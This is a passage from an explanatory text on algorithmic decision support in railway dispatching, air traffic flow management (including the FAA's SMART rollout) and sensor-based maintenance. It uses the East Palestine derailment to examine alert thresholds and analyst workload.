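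Norway tested the program without such limits on the line from Stavanger to Moi, which is 123 km long and has 16 stations. About 100 trains used the line every 12 hours, many of them on the busy double-track stretch near Stavanger. Whenever a train's status changed, the program calculated a new plan and displayed it as a graph of train movements. The dispatcher could follow the plan or ignore it. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that developed the program, reports that between February and October 2014 the program solved the problem about 40,000 times, typically finding the best plan in two to four seconds.

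The Stavanger trial showed that a solver can calculate plans fast enough for a regional line. It is much weaker evidence about punctuality, because the program calculated 40,000 plans, but that figure does not measure how many of them dispatchers used or how many minutes they saved. The Norwegian operator later suspended use of the tool until it could invite bids for new nationwide signalling. SINTEF also adapted the tool for another line.

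According to Lamorgese and colleagues, dispatchers almost always follow the program's suggestions. This may be because the advice is good, or because busy dispatchers have stopped checking it.

### OptDis against a dispatcher

In her experiment at RWTH Aachen University, Liebhold could repeat exactly the same delays, which solved a problem that Milan's engineers could not. She used a model railway that represents about 100 km of line with 11 stations. Each of 20 test cases ran twice, once with OptDis making the decisions and once with an experienced dispatcher. The dispatcher worked with six monitors, which showed predicted conflicts but suggested no solutions. OptDis calculated a new plan every minute, usually in less than five seconds.

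Liebhold drew the initial delays at random from distributions that the German railway uses for planning. She then measured how much each train's delay grew or shrank during its journey and multiplied this change by the train's weight. The percentages below are based on her totals.

| Traffic | Test cases | Change in weighted delay with OptDis | Change with the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 trains an hour | 5 | −53% | −45% |
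| 18 trains an hour | 5 | −10% | +26% |
| 18 trains an hour, with more on the line at once | 10 | −29% | −0.5% |

OptDis had the better weighted result in 18 of 20 cases, including four of the five with light traffic. Liebhold saw no significant advantage for OptDis in light traffic, but a large one in heavy traffic.

The dispatcher seems to have had most difficulty noticing conflicts in time. In one case that Liebhold constructed, a late freight train was about to hold up a long-distance passenger train. OptDis stopped the freight train at a station and let the passenger train overtake it. The dispatcher noticed the conflict only after the freight train had passed the last suitable place to stop, and the passenger train lost another four minutes. In three other constructed cases, OptDis and the dispatcher did equally well on punctuality. The dispatcher also reported concentrating on the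 busiest lines and often neglecting a quieter single-track branch.

The monitors already displayed the conflicts, so decision support that only gave a better warning might not have been enough. Software that proposed a solution could save the dispatcher the time needed to work one out, but the dispatcher would still have to look at it.

Liebhold's scoring favoured the software because she judged both sides by weighted delay, which OptDis was minimising, while the dispatcher worked largely by intuition. A dispatcher who held a train for 50 connecting passengers would have lost points. Only one dispatcher took part, so we can't tell from the results how much dispatchers differ. OptDis also couldn't cancel a train, turn one back early or send it through different stations, all options that a real control room needs, and it didn't consider whether passengers would miss their connections.

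The Aachen and Milan trials have different weaknesses. The Milan trial used real trains but couldn't rerun the same hour, while the Aachen trial could repeat the same delays but only on a model. Software did better than people in both, which makes the conclusion more credible for small networks with heavy traffic. Neither trial tested a week of snow, broken signals and missing drivers.

### The German pilot

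DB InfraGO, which manages most of Germany's railway tracks, has been testing an assistant, ADA-PMB, with dispatchers in live operation. Testing began on Berlin's suburban network, and in November 2022 a trial started in Frankfurt, where fast, regional and freight trains share tracks. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, list six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day, four of which have mixed traffic.

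The program takes a snapshot of the trains, tracks and signals in its area and usually plans the next 20 minutes. It minimises delay at passenger and freight stops, taking account of train priorities. The solver has 60 seconds, and the program discards any plan that it can't prove to be within 10% of the best. For example, it keeps a plan with 100 minutes of weighted delay only if the solver has shown that no plan could have much less than 90. Since a minute has passed, the program then compares the plan with the latest train positions. It turns the plan into recommendations, such as changing the order of two trains or using a different track.

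A machine learning model predicts likely speed profiles for some trains, and the solver uses these predictions as hints about where to search. Zieger and Richta rejected machine learning for making the decision itself. DB InfraGO must treat competing train companies equally, and it would struggle to explain why a learned model had made one company's train wait for another's. A solver's weights and constraints can be inspected, and the proven gap gives the railway some evidence that it didn't overlook a much better plan.

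A single program can't plan a large network as a whole, so each area has its own. Suppose the program for one area lets a fast train overtake a slow one just before the boundary. If the program for the next area still has them in the old order, it may hold an oncoming train until both have passed. Programs for neighbouring areas can exchange their latest plans to avoid this, but they finish calculating at different times and may need several rounds before their plans match. Even then, the combined plan may not be the best one.

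Much of the difficulty in the pilot was in acting on the software's advice. ADA-PMB displayed its advice in a window separate from the main control system. A dispatcher had to read it, find the trains on another screen, decide whether it made sense, and telephone the signal setter, who controls the signals in a smaller area. Zieger and Richta acknowledge that as a result dispatchers left some recommendations unused, especially when there were many conflicts. In Aachen, the software had its greatest advantage at those times. DB InfraGO therefore plans to put the advice into the main system. The dispatcher would accept or reject it there, and then the signal setter would do the same. They would need to talk only if they disagreed.

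Zieger and Richta, who work for DB InfraGO, report positive feedback and some criticism from users but give no delay figures. The pilot is good evidence of what it takes to fit a solver into a control room, but it remains unclear whether it made German trains more punctual.

### Why a metro terminal was easier

The same software can act on its own for some trains and only advise on others. In eastern Latvia, the system that Lamorgese and colleagues described in 2015 sent its decisions about freight trains directly to the signals, but a dispatcher had to approve its decisions about passenger trains. The same solver handled both kinds of train on the same lines, so the difference presumably reflected whom a mistake would affect.

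Milan's terminals suited automatic execution for several reasons. One company ran the service, and the stations were small enough to describe in full. The solver had to keep departures in timetable order, so it mostly chose tracks and the timing of movements. It never had to weigh freight delays against passenger delays. Trains ran 90 seconds apart, which left little time for a person to approve each move. The Lötschberg Base Tunnel in Switzerland, another small and clearly bounded system, has had automatic dispatching since 2009.

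A main-line railway has to settle questions that Milan could avoid, because its trains differ in speed and value and may belong to several companies. According to Liebhold, many local restrictions, such as which types of train may use a particular track, are still not recorded digitally. A solver that lacks data on a restriction may propose a move that violates it. A dispatcher who knows the station will reject the move, but automatic execution would send it to the interlocking, which might also reject it or might let the train take an unsuitable track.

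Past disappointments also made railways cautious about automation. Mannino wrote in 2011 that network operators were widely reluctant to rely on automatic systems, partly because earlier attempts with expert systems and fixed rules had failed. Lamorgese and colleagues add that early optimisation projects had delivered less than promised. *Train Dispatching* (2018), a review of research and practice, found few successful installations and noted that their results were only partly available to outsiders.

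Some main-line stations have gone further. *An optimized, automatic TMS in operations in Roma Tiburtina and Monfalcone stations* describes a system for two large Italian stations. Its first version began operating in February 2014. The system runs two algorithms, one exact and one approximate, so it has a second source of plans. A large station is much more complicated than a metro terminal, but it still has a clear boundary.

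### Main lines and metros up to 2026

Published accounts suggest that dispatchers on most main lines still approve changes to the order of trains themselves. Since 2009, Switzerland has used a system that detects conflicts and suggests solutions, and Belgium adopted it in 2016. Germany introduced a system based on the Swiss software in 2022, separately from the ADA-PMB pilot. In 2024, Liebhold still described fully automatic dispatching as rare and confined to small parts of networks.

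The American freight railway Union Pacific has used optimisation on a far larger scale. Mannino, who helped to develop the railway's system, says Union Pacific asked for it in 2017 and that by autumn 2021 it was working in all 12 of the railway's regions, where about 1,000 trains are running at any time. Union Pacific describes it as a planner that works out how trains should meet and pass across 32,000 miles of railway.

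Transport Journal's *New system to manage train movement* (2021) reports that the planner can sometimes correct a problem without the dispatcher. Dispatchers still use the wider control system to set switches and signals and to issue permissions to trains, according to Union Pacific's *Team Effort Leads to Successful Computer-Aided Dispatching Cutover*. Union Pacific therefore seems to combine decision support with some automatic execution.

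Union Pacific's example weakens the argument that main-line networks are too large for a solver. But the company mostly carries freight and dispatches its own network, so it can probably justify which train waits more easily than DB InfraGO can. Mannino's 2025 account gives the system's size but doesn't compare delays before and after its introduction, so the largest known deployment adds little to the evidence from Milan and Aachen on whether software does better than dispatchers.

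Researchers are also trying to extend automatic control to more complicated metros. Fernández-Rodríguez and co-authors recently proposed a method for lines with branches and trains that turn back before the terminus. It depends on continuous communication between the trains and the control centre, which lets the software adjust trains along the whole line instead of only at its ends.

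## Delaying and rerouting flights across an airspace

On a railway, the interlocking keeps trains apart while a dispatcher or a program decides their order. In the air, people do both jobs, at different times. Controllers keep aircraft apart minute by minute by telling pilots to turn, climb, descend or slow down. In most high-altitude airspace under radar, aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Flow management happens hours earlier, when traffic managers compare the number of flights expected at an airport or sector with the number it can handle, then decide which flights to hold on the ground and which to reroute.

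A poor flow plan mostly causes delay, as a poor order of trains does. But a controller can follow only a limited number of aircraft at once, and no device takes over when a plan sends too many into one sector. Flow management therefore protects controllers' ability to keep aircraft apart. Managers usually prefer to hold flights before take-off, because an aircraft at the gate burns almost no fuel and does not need to land soon.

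A command center in Warrenton, Virginia, leads the work of delaying and rerouting flights in the United States. According to the FAA, the country has up to 50,000 flights a day, with 5,000 aircraft in the air at the busiest times. Traffic managers can predict where flights will be only because airlines file flight plans, so when Britain's flight-plan system failed in 2023, controllers had to restrict traffic.

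### Rationing by schedule

When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft an airport can accept, the FAA can start a ground delay programme. Specialists choose the arrival rate and the programme's duration. Software then gives each flight a landing slot and subtracts the expected flying time to calculate its takeoff time.

Flights receive slots in the order they were scheduled to arrive, a rule called ration-by-schedule. Suppose flights 1 to 4 are due at 10:00, 10:02, 10:04 and 10:06, and a storm leaves one slot every four minutes. They land at 10:00, 10:04, 10:08 and 10:12. Their delays are 0, 2, 4 and 6 minutes, or 12 minutes in all.

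If the airport stays this restricted, the queue grows quickly. When flights are due every d minutes and slots come every s minutes, the total delay of the first n flights is

(s − d) × n(n − 1)/2

With d = 2 and s = 4, four flights lose a total of 12 minutes, 30 flights lose 870 and 60 flights lose 3,540. Doubling the number of flights roughly quadruples the total delay, so a specialist's estimate of how long the storm will last matters at least as much as the software's arithmetic. If the storm clears early, flights that have already waited can't recover the lost time. The FAA therefore often exempts flights from distant airports, which would have to take their delay long before anyone knew whether it was necessary, and flights from nearby airports wait longer as a result.

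Now suppose the airline operating flight 2 cancels it. Flight 3 can move up to 10:04 and flight 4 to 10:08, which leaves only two minutes of delay. The FAA calls this "compression."

The cancelling airline has first claim on any benefit. Suppose the example also includes flight 5, due at 10:08 with a slot at 10:16, and that airline X operates flights 2 and 5. When X cancels flight 2, it keeps its claim to the 10:04 slot, but flight 5 can't arrive that early. The program therefore moves flight 3 into the 10:04 slot and gives X flight 3's old 10:08 slot, which flight 5 can use.

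| Flight | Due | First slot | If everyone simply moves up | If airline X benefits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| 2 (airline X) | 10:02 | 10:04 | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| 3 | 10:04 | 10:08 | 10:04 | 10:04 |
| 4 | 10:06 | 10:12 | 10:08 | 10:12 |
| 5 (airline X) | 10:08 | 10:16 | 10:12 | 10:08 |

Both versions leave six minutes of delay. X's first claim makes flight 5 four minutes earlier and flight 4 four minutes later than they would otherwise have been, but flight 4 is still no later than it was before the cancellation. The first claim also gives X a reason to report the cancellation as soon as it decides to cancel. If X said nothing, the 10:04 slot could go unused while other aircraft sat at their gates.

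The FAA's earlier method discouraged airlines from reporting delays. Until the late 1990s, the FAA ordered flights by their latest estimated arrival time instead of the timetable, so an airline that reported a mechanical delay could lose its place in the queue and have to wait again for a slot. Under ration-by-schedule, a late flight's slot still belongs to its airline.

An airline can also swap slots among its own flights, as long as each flight can reach its new slot in time. It might give an earlier slot to an aircraft full of connecting passengers and make a half-empty one wait. The FAA rations slots to airlines and lets them decide which flights use them, so it doesn't need to know what each flight is worth.

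### Slots in Europe

Europe's flow managers work for Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation. Its slot allocation program also assigns slots to flights in order, but it uses the order in which they would reach the restricted airport or sector under their flight plans, not the published timetable. For the four flights in the example, the result would normally be the same. About two hours before each flight's departure, the program sends the airline a take-off time, and the aircraft may leave from five minutes before that time to ten minutes after it. If a flight would cross several restricted sectors, the sector with the longest delay determines its slot.

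Eurocontrol's staff and national flow managers decide when a restriction is needed and how many flights an hour it will allow. The program then automatically allocates slots and keeps searching for better ones without anyone approving each change, although an airline can ask staff for help with a particular flight. When an airline cancels a flight, the program offers the slot to others in the queue, and the airline has no general right to benefit first. European airlines can request swaps between their flights, but the American rule gives airlines a stronger reason to report a cancellation early.

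Neither system tries to minimise total cost across the airspace. A solver that minimised passengers' total delay would put a full wide-body aircraft ahead of a small regional jet, and the airline with the regional jets would object. That airline could also dispute every weight in the objective, as train companies might with the weights in OptDis. In a queue, an airline can check its slot for itself, and no rival can move up by exaggerating the value of its flight.

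American airlines helped design ration-by-schedule through what the FAA calls collaborative decision making, in which government and industry jointly manage shortages of capacity. Airlines now give the FAA early notice of delays and cancellations, which they used to withhold. This is better evidence that they think the rule is fair than their compliance alone, because they can't ignore the slots. Airlines have accepted an algorithm's decisions about their flights where they helped choose its fairness rule and can predict what it will do.

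### Waiting or going round

When a storm blocks a route rather than an airport, an airline may be able to avoid a ground delay by flying a longer route. Suppose a flight would have to wait 40 minutes on the ground for its usual route but could leave immediately on a detour. The detour adds 15 minutes of flying. Counting the extra fuel, the airline considers that as bad as a 25-minute wait, so it should take the detour.

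The FAA has a procedure that can make this choice automatically. An airline submits a list of acceptable routes and gives each one a penalty in minutes. The program follows a known rule, adding the ground delay on each route to its penalty and choosing the route with the lowest total, here 25 minutes instead of 40. If a flight is short of crew hours, the airline might give the same detour a penalty of 50 minutes, so the flight would wait instead.

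This works for routes the airline has thought to list. Finding a good route is harder, because its value depends on where the weather and other aircraft will be when the flight gets there. Flyways, made by the startup Air Space Intelligence, looks for good routes.

### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

In 2021, Alaska Airlines became the first airline to use Flyways. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes the airline's operations control centre near Seattle, where dispatchers plan most of its roughly 1,500 daily flights. Each dispatcher has up to five screens showing traffic, weather and high-altitude winds. Flyways combines this information, predicts what a flight will encounter, and suggests routes that may be more efficient. The dispatcher can compare the options and choose one.

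Dispatchers distrusted Flyways at first. Bret Peyton, who manages the control centre, said it took a while to convince them that it was a decision-making aid and would not "run rogue and make weird decisions". Another difficulty, according to Phillip Buckendorf, head of Air Space Intelligence, was that many users had spent 10 or 20 years making decisions from displays of current conditions and now had to rely on a prediction. A dispatcher can't check a prediction of congestion two hours from now against a pilot's report, the way they can check a map of current weather.

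Peyton said that opinion changed fairly quickly once dispatchers saw the results. But when a flight arrives early on a suggested route, dispatchers can't observe how long the original route would have taken that day.

Alaska says Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. The fuel saving averages less than two gallons per Alaska flight. The hours and fuel figures are hard to reconcile. A Boeing 737 burns about 800 gallons an hour, so saving even 10,000 hours in the air should save about eight million gallons. The hours figure may cover several years or include time that didn't save fuel at the usual rate.

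The figures Alaska gave Rose also leave out how often dispatchers accept a suggested route, which would help in judging both the software and its supervisors. If dispatchers accepted a third of the routes, they would evidently be rejecting many that the software rated better. If they accepted nearly all of them, the figure would be harder to interpret, as it was with the train dispatchers who almost always followed their program's advice.

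Delta and United now use Flyways too. When the software advises only one airline, it can treat other traffic as roughly fixed. If Alaska sends one aircraft through a gap the software finds between two storms, the gap stays nearly empty, but three large airlines given the same suggestion may fill it. A system for the whole country has to predict how its own advice will change the traffic, and someone has to decide which flights can use the gap.

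### How SMART came about

The FAA's version is SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported in April 2026 that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, was personally leading the project and that Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the time that the aim was for controllers to learn of a conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead, instead of 15 minutes, when a slight change to one flight's path would avoid it.

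Air Space Intelligence won the 12-year, $875 million contract in June. Airways' *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment* states that the contract covers both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services, the wider platform that contains it. The Star's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026) describes one tool that maps flights' expected paths and another that finds congestion or possible conflicts and suggests what to do about them.

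The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a planning layer that works alongside existing ones. It is meant to give the FAA and airlines the same picture of the day ahead, so that they can agree on routes and departure times before flights depart. They now often plan from different data and may discover a conflict only when an aircraft is at the gate or in the air. The stated goal is "zero delays at the start of the day".

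SMART takes in about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing. One intended use is to close less airspace during storms. The FAA currently blocks off affected areas as large rectangles, but a line of thunderstorms is irregular and may have gaps that aircraft can fly through safely, according to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026). More precise information about a storm would let managers keep some of those gaps open.

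Officials also want the system to predict conditions up to six months ahead, according to Daleo, in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Anyone with all the timetables can see months ahead if airlines have scheduled, say, 40 arrivals in an hour at an airport that can take 35, though nobody can forecast a thunderstorm that early. Fixing the schedule means moving an airline's flight, which is a commercial decision as well as an operating one. Bedford has said that SMART isn't intended to "nationalise" airline schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator*.

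### What the airlines couldn't find out

Three days before the launch, airlines were still unsure whether they could opt out, whether controllers themselves would use the AI, and whether they had to train their own staff, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. By then there had been about three months of nearly weekly meetings. Airlines had also worried that the FAA would use the system to cancel or reschedule more flights to relieve bottlenecks. Their alarm eased when officials said they would use SMART in a limited way at first. Bedford promised a 90-day test before any wider use.

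Airlines went through a similar change in the 1990s, when the FAA began rationing slots by schedule. They knew then who would get each slot and what would happen if they cancelled a flight, but with SMART they were asking whether they had to take part.

The FAA began using the system on 21 September 2026 for traffic around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that the system doesn't control aircraft and that FAA staff must review its recommendations. Specialists in Washington study its output and send scheduling advice to the command center in Warrenton, which forwards the advice to air traffic facilities. Managers there decide whether to use it, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

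### Calls for a pause

On 9 October, Representative April McClain Delaney, Senator Chris Van Hollen and 23 other lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend SMART around Washington until the agency answered their questions. They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. According to Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*, they asked whether the FAA had completed a signed safety risk document, whether it had shortened any reviews to meet the launch date, and how the system performed in severe weather or with poor data.

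Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that Don Beyer, one of the signatories, had said a week earlier that a conversation with Bedford had relieved some of his worries. Beyer evidently still had questions when he signed.

House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. In their letter of 13 October, they warned that the software could interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", and complained that the safety workforce had received little training. The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026).

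The FAA replied that it was still testing the system and training employees, and that local managers could decline the system's advice. A participant in the project had also said in the spring that the project wasn't focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*). Because controllers still separate the aircraft, a bad recommendation is more likely to cause a delay than a collision. But advice based on a wrong forecast could still crowd a sector, so the FAA would need to show how often the forecasts are wrong and how much warning controllers get.

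### Fifty days of results

On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its air route traffic control centers, which handle flights between airports. This was 50 days after the Washington launch instead of 90. The announcement didn't address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

The FAA counted 180 reroutes that SMART had contributed to by then, saving an average of about 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel each. In total, that is about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons, from fewer than four flights a day. The agency's best example was a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. Neither city is near Washington, so specialists had apparently used the system well beyond the three airports.

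Such a small sample can show that the system sometimes finds a better route, but not that the airspace as a whole ran better, because a rerouted flight takes up room elsewhere and the FAA's averages cover only the flights it moved. Those averages also depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken without the change. They don't show how the system would perform on a day when storms close several large airports and hundreds of flights need new routes at once. The travel news site PhocusWire had already reported analysts' doubts that the FAA could finish the project as fast as it planned.

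On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Radar data and communication with aircraft had become inconsistent while more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air. At least 827 flights had diverted by early evening. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old telecommunications equipment (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Duffy said there was "no possible way" that SMART had contributed, because it has no connection to the two main systems that supply controllers' displays. Air Space Intelligence also denied any link.

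Duffy's reason rules out the most direct way SMART could have disrupted controllers, but the failure was in the network. Stronger evidence for his conclusion comes from CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), in which sources said that an update to that network had caused a reboot and then a crash. Officials had found no sign that AI was involved, though the investigation was still open when they spoke.

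### When everyone plans around a recommendation

Officials describe SMART as decision support, and at each stage a person can formally reject its recommendations, but accounts differ on who that person is. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes The New York Times as writing that controllers can heed or ignore the recommendations. In its launch announcement, the FAA gives that choice to the leaders of each facility. The lawmakers asked whether a controller or traffic management specialist could override a recommendation after the facility's leaders had accepted it. If not, controllers would have to treat the recommendation as an instruction.

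Refusing a recommendation also becomes harder as others act on it. Suppose the command center recommends sending 12 flights through sector B instead of sector A. The airlines load fuel for the longer route and warn connecting passengers, and managers fill the space in sector A with other traffic. If sector B's managers change their minds 20 minutes before departure, the 12 flights can't simply return to sector A. The managers still have the authority to decline, but declining could now delay more flights than accepting a mediocre plan. They have a real choice only if the recommendation arrives early and an alternative remains available.

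Airlines face a different problem if they are free to opt out. Suppose 30 flights plan to enter a sector in an hour but it can take only 25, so SMART recommends that five leave later. An airline that refuses may fly on time because its rivals have agreed to wait. If every airline refuses for this reason, the FAA has to impose delays. Ration-by-schedule avoids this because it applies to everyone in the programme and sets in advance who waits.

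SMART could use the same solution. It could find the shortage early, with an agreed rule determining which flights move and each airline choosing among its own flights. The FAA could instead let the software look for the most efficient plan overall, but someone would then have to define "most efficient" and decide how much delay one airline should accept so that others can avoid more. Bedford told a House subcommittee in September that the system would work by "adjusting departure times, routes, and timing at designated points enroute". The fact sheet describes airlines and the FAA agreeing on the most efficient routes and times, but gives no rule for sharing the delay when they disagree.

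The FAA could also show how much choice people have in practice by publishing how many recommendations they decline. Without that number, readers can't tell whether its 180 reroutes came from 190 proposals by SMART or 2,000. The FAA would also need to report who declined and how long before departure, since a facility that declines freely the day before may accept almost everything in the last hour. Even a high acceptance rate would not necessarily mean the recommendations were good, because in a flight-planning experiment an early suggestion from the computer drew some users towards a poor route. The lawmakers had asked how the FAA records and evaluates these decisions, but the agency did not answer that question when it announced the nationwide expansion.

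## Deciding from sensor readings when a vehicle must stop or be repaired

Crew schedules, train orders and flight routes depend on vehicles being fit to run. For a long time, maintenance departments kept vehicles fit mainly by inspecting and replacing parts at fixed intervals, such as the check every 50 flying hours in Grandeau's example. Fixed intervals are easy to plan around, but parts wear at different rates. If mechanics replace every pump of one type after 5,000 hours, they discard many that would have lasted much longer, and a pump that wears out after 3,000 hours still fails in service.

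Under condition-based maintenance, mechanics repair a part when measurements suggest that it is starting to fail. Software compares each sensor reading with a threshold. If the reading is over the threshold, the software alerts a person, who stops the vehicle, books a repair or keeps monitoring the part.

Dispatchers had to compare the readings from the hot-box detectors that Devoe saw in 1974. Today's detectors use infrared sensors to measure the temperature of the bearings at both ends of each axle as a train passes, and software evaluates the readings. Alarms go directly to the train crew, but alerts go to a remote analyst, and the crew hears about an alert only if someone calls them.

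An overheating bearing can destroy itself quickly. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024), on a derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, describes how this happens. Friction between parts inside the bearing produces heat that breaks down the lubricant, and eventually the moving parts seize. The axle then overheats until the section inside the bearing fails, and the car loses its support and derails.

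### Where to set the threshold

According to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety in the United States, a bearing in good condition usually runs 20–25°F hotter than the surrounding air. Some good bearings get much hotter, especially in strong sun, and some failing ones are still fairly cool when they pass a detector, so no temperature threshold separates good bearings from failing ones perfectly.

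To illustrate the choice with invented figures, suppose 100,000 bearings pass a railway's detectors and ten of them are failing. Each flagged bearing is on a different train, and the railway stops every one of those trains.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failing bearings caught | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sound bearings flagged | 10 (1 in 10,000) | 100 (1 in 1,000) |
| Trains stopped | 16 | 109 |
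| Share of stops that find a fault | 38% | 8% |

The lower threshold catches three more failing bearings and stops 90 more sound trains, or 30 for each extra fault. Most of the stops are needless even though the detector is right about 99.9% of sound bearings, because sound bearings outnumber failing ones by about 10,000 to one. If a fraction p of bearings is failing, and the detector catches a fraction s of those but also flags a fraction f of the sound ones, the share of stops that find a fault is

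ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, f must be very small too, or false alarms will outnumber real ones.

A second test can reduce unnecessary stops. Suppose the railway stops a train only if the flagged bearing is also much hotter than the one at the other end of its axle, known as its mate. Sun and a hot day warm both bearings, while a fault usually heats only one. If this test clears 90 of the 100 sound bearings and none of the nine failing ones, the railway makes 19 stops, nearly half of them for a failing bearing.

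A railway can also use two thresholds, with an alarm for the highest readings and an alert for the doubtful ones. Alerts don't delay trains, so the lower threshold can be quite sensitive. But an analyst then has to pick out the few failing bearings from the many sound ones before the failing ones give way.

### East Palestine, 3 February 2023

Norfolk Southern, a large freight railway in the eastern United States, used this arrangement in 2023. Its train 32N left Toledo, Ohio, on the afternoon of 3 February with 149 cars, including 20 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. A bearing on the 23rd car, a hopper, was about to fail.

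Over about five hours that afternoon and evening, the train passed nine detectors, which measured the bearing at between 21°F and 44°F above air temperature. The readings showed no steady rise, and the ninth, at Sebring, was lower than the first. After that the bearing heated quickly.

| Time | Place | Bearing temperature above the air | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:47 | Sebring | 38°F | No message |
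| 20:13 | Salem | 103°F | Alert to the analyst |
| 20:52 | East Palestine | 253°F | Alarm to the crew |

The jump in temperature between Sebring and Salem triggered an alert for a sudden spike, which the software classed as non-critical.

A single analyst on a 12-hour shift was watching the alerts from Norfolk Southern's whole network that night. When the Salem alert arrived, he was dealing with critical alarms on three other trains. "Honestly I didn't see it when it first came in," he told investigators, according to WFMJ's *Norfolk Southern worker says he was simultaneously managing other trains*.

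The next detector was 19 miles away. The failing bearing passed it at 20:52:45, and the crew heard the alarm over the radio 34 seconds later. The engineer was already slowing for a red signal. About a minute after the alarm, 38 cars derailed.

Three of the tank cars broke open and a fire started. Authorities evacuated about 2,100 residents for five days. On 6 February, the railway's contractors released and burned the vinyl chloride, a flammable gas, from five other tank cars because they feared an explosion. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that this was unnecessary, although Norfolk Southern still defends the decision.

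### A burning bearing that measured 103°F

A security camera near the Salem detector filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as the train passed. Another camera filmed the bearing glowing at New Waterford 33 minutes later. Norfolk Southern didn't own either camera and had no access to the footage at the time.

Anyone watching the first video would have known that the train had to stop, but the detector's reading was well below the alarm threshold. The FRA later found that the detector was working as designed, but a failing bearing heats up on the inside, and the heat takes time to reach the outer surface, where an infrared sensor can detect it. The NTSB concluded in 2024 that this type of detector is likely to show misleadingly low temperatures.

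A threshold for the surface temperature therefore has to allow for a hotter interior, and Norfolk Southern's did not allow enough. The NTSB reports that crew alarms began at 170°F above the surrounding air. The FRA puts the figure at 200°F and says that readings between 170°F and 200°F went only to the analyst. The Salem reading was far below both figures.

The railway could also act on a change in temperature. If readings from several detectors showed a bearing getting hotter, the software sent a code 853 alert, and the train had to be inspected. A single sudden rise produced only a code 953 alert, which did not require an inspection. The bearing on train 32N had shown no trend before Salem, so the software sent a code 953 alert.

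Norfolk Southern did not have to follow an industry-wide definition of a dangerous trend. Each of the six largest North American freight railways used its own algorithm, according to the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body. The same series of readings could presumably lead to an inspection on one railway and no action on another.

### Too few analysts, or too little to act on

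The FRA considered that having one analyst on duty "may have contributed" to the accident. The analyst's workload supports this. He said he handled roughly 300 train alerts in a shift, an average of one every two and a half minutes, and that a second person would have helped. PBS reported that he worked from home without formal breaks for lunch or the bathroom. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, criticized this arrangement.

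But an analyst who noticed the alert immediately would have had little reason to stop the train. According to PBS's account of the NTSB's findings, the rules required no action after only one elevated reading, so he would have kept watching. The FRA describes slightly more demanding instructions, under which the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and e-mail the network operations centre. The instructions set no deadline for any of this and didn't specify what the centre should do with the e-mail.

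A crew that received a call might have decided to stop, but normal practice made a call unlikely. The analyst told investigators that the rule of thumb was to wait for three trending alerts before contacting a crew. The bearing on train 32N failed about 40 minutes after its first alert and passed only one more detector in that time, so it could not have produced three alerts.

The rules and the sensors explain the accident better than the staffing does. If Norfolk Southern had put three analysts on duty with no other changes, one of them would probably have seen the alert at 20:13, watched for another reading, and received it at 20:52, just before the crew's alarm sounded. If the railway had kept its single analyst but sent every 953 alert to the crew with an order to stop and inspect, the crew would have stopped near Salem and probably found the bearing on fire.

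Staffing would have mattered more if the rule had been better but still relied on the analyst. If he had been required to call the crew within five minutes, dealing with the three other trains could have made him miss that deadline. The software had also labelled those trains critical and this one non-critical, so even a careful analyst would have dealt with them first. He was formally responsible for judging the alerts, but the software's labels largely determined which ones he had time for.

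The FRA suggests that a rule to stop after every sudden rise might have prevented the derailment, but such a rule would also have delayed trains. The FRA's report doesn't give the number of 953 alerts in a normal week or the share that came from sound bearings. If half of the bearings that set off alerts were failing, the case for stopping would be overwhelming. If only one in 500 were, the railway might do better to slow the train, or to call the crew and have them look back along it, until another detector could take a reading.

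### When people overrule the alarm

A clear warning doesn't help if staff override it. In February 2023, ProPublica's *A Norfolk Southern policy lets officials order crews to ignore safety alerts* described a rule that let the railway's help desk tell a crew to disregard a warning if the desk had information "confirming it is safe to proceed". The train could then continue at up to 30 mph to the next detector. The rulebook did not specify what information was sufficient.

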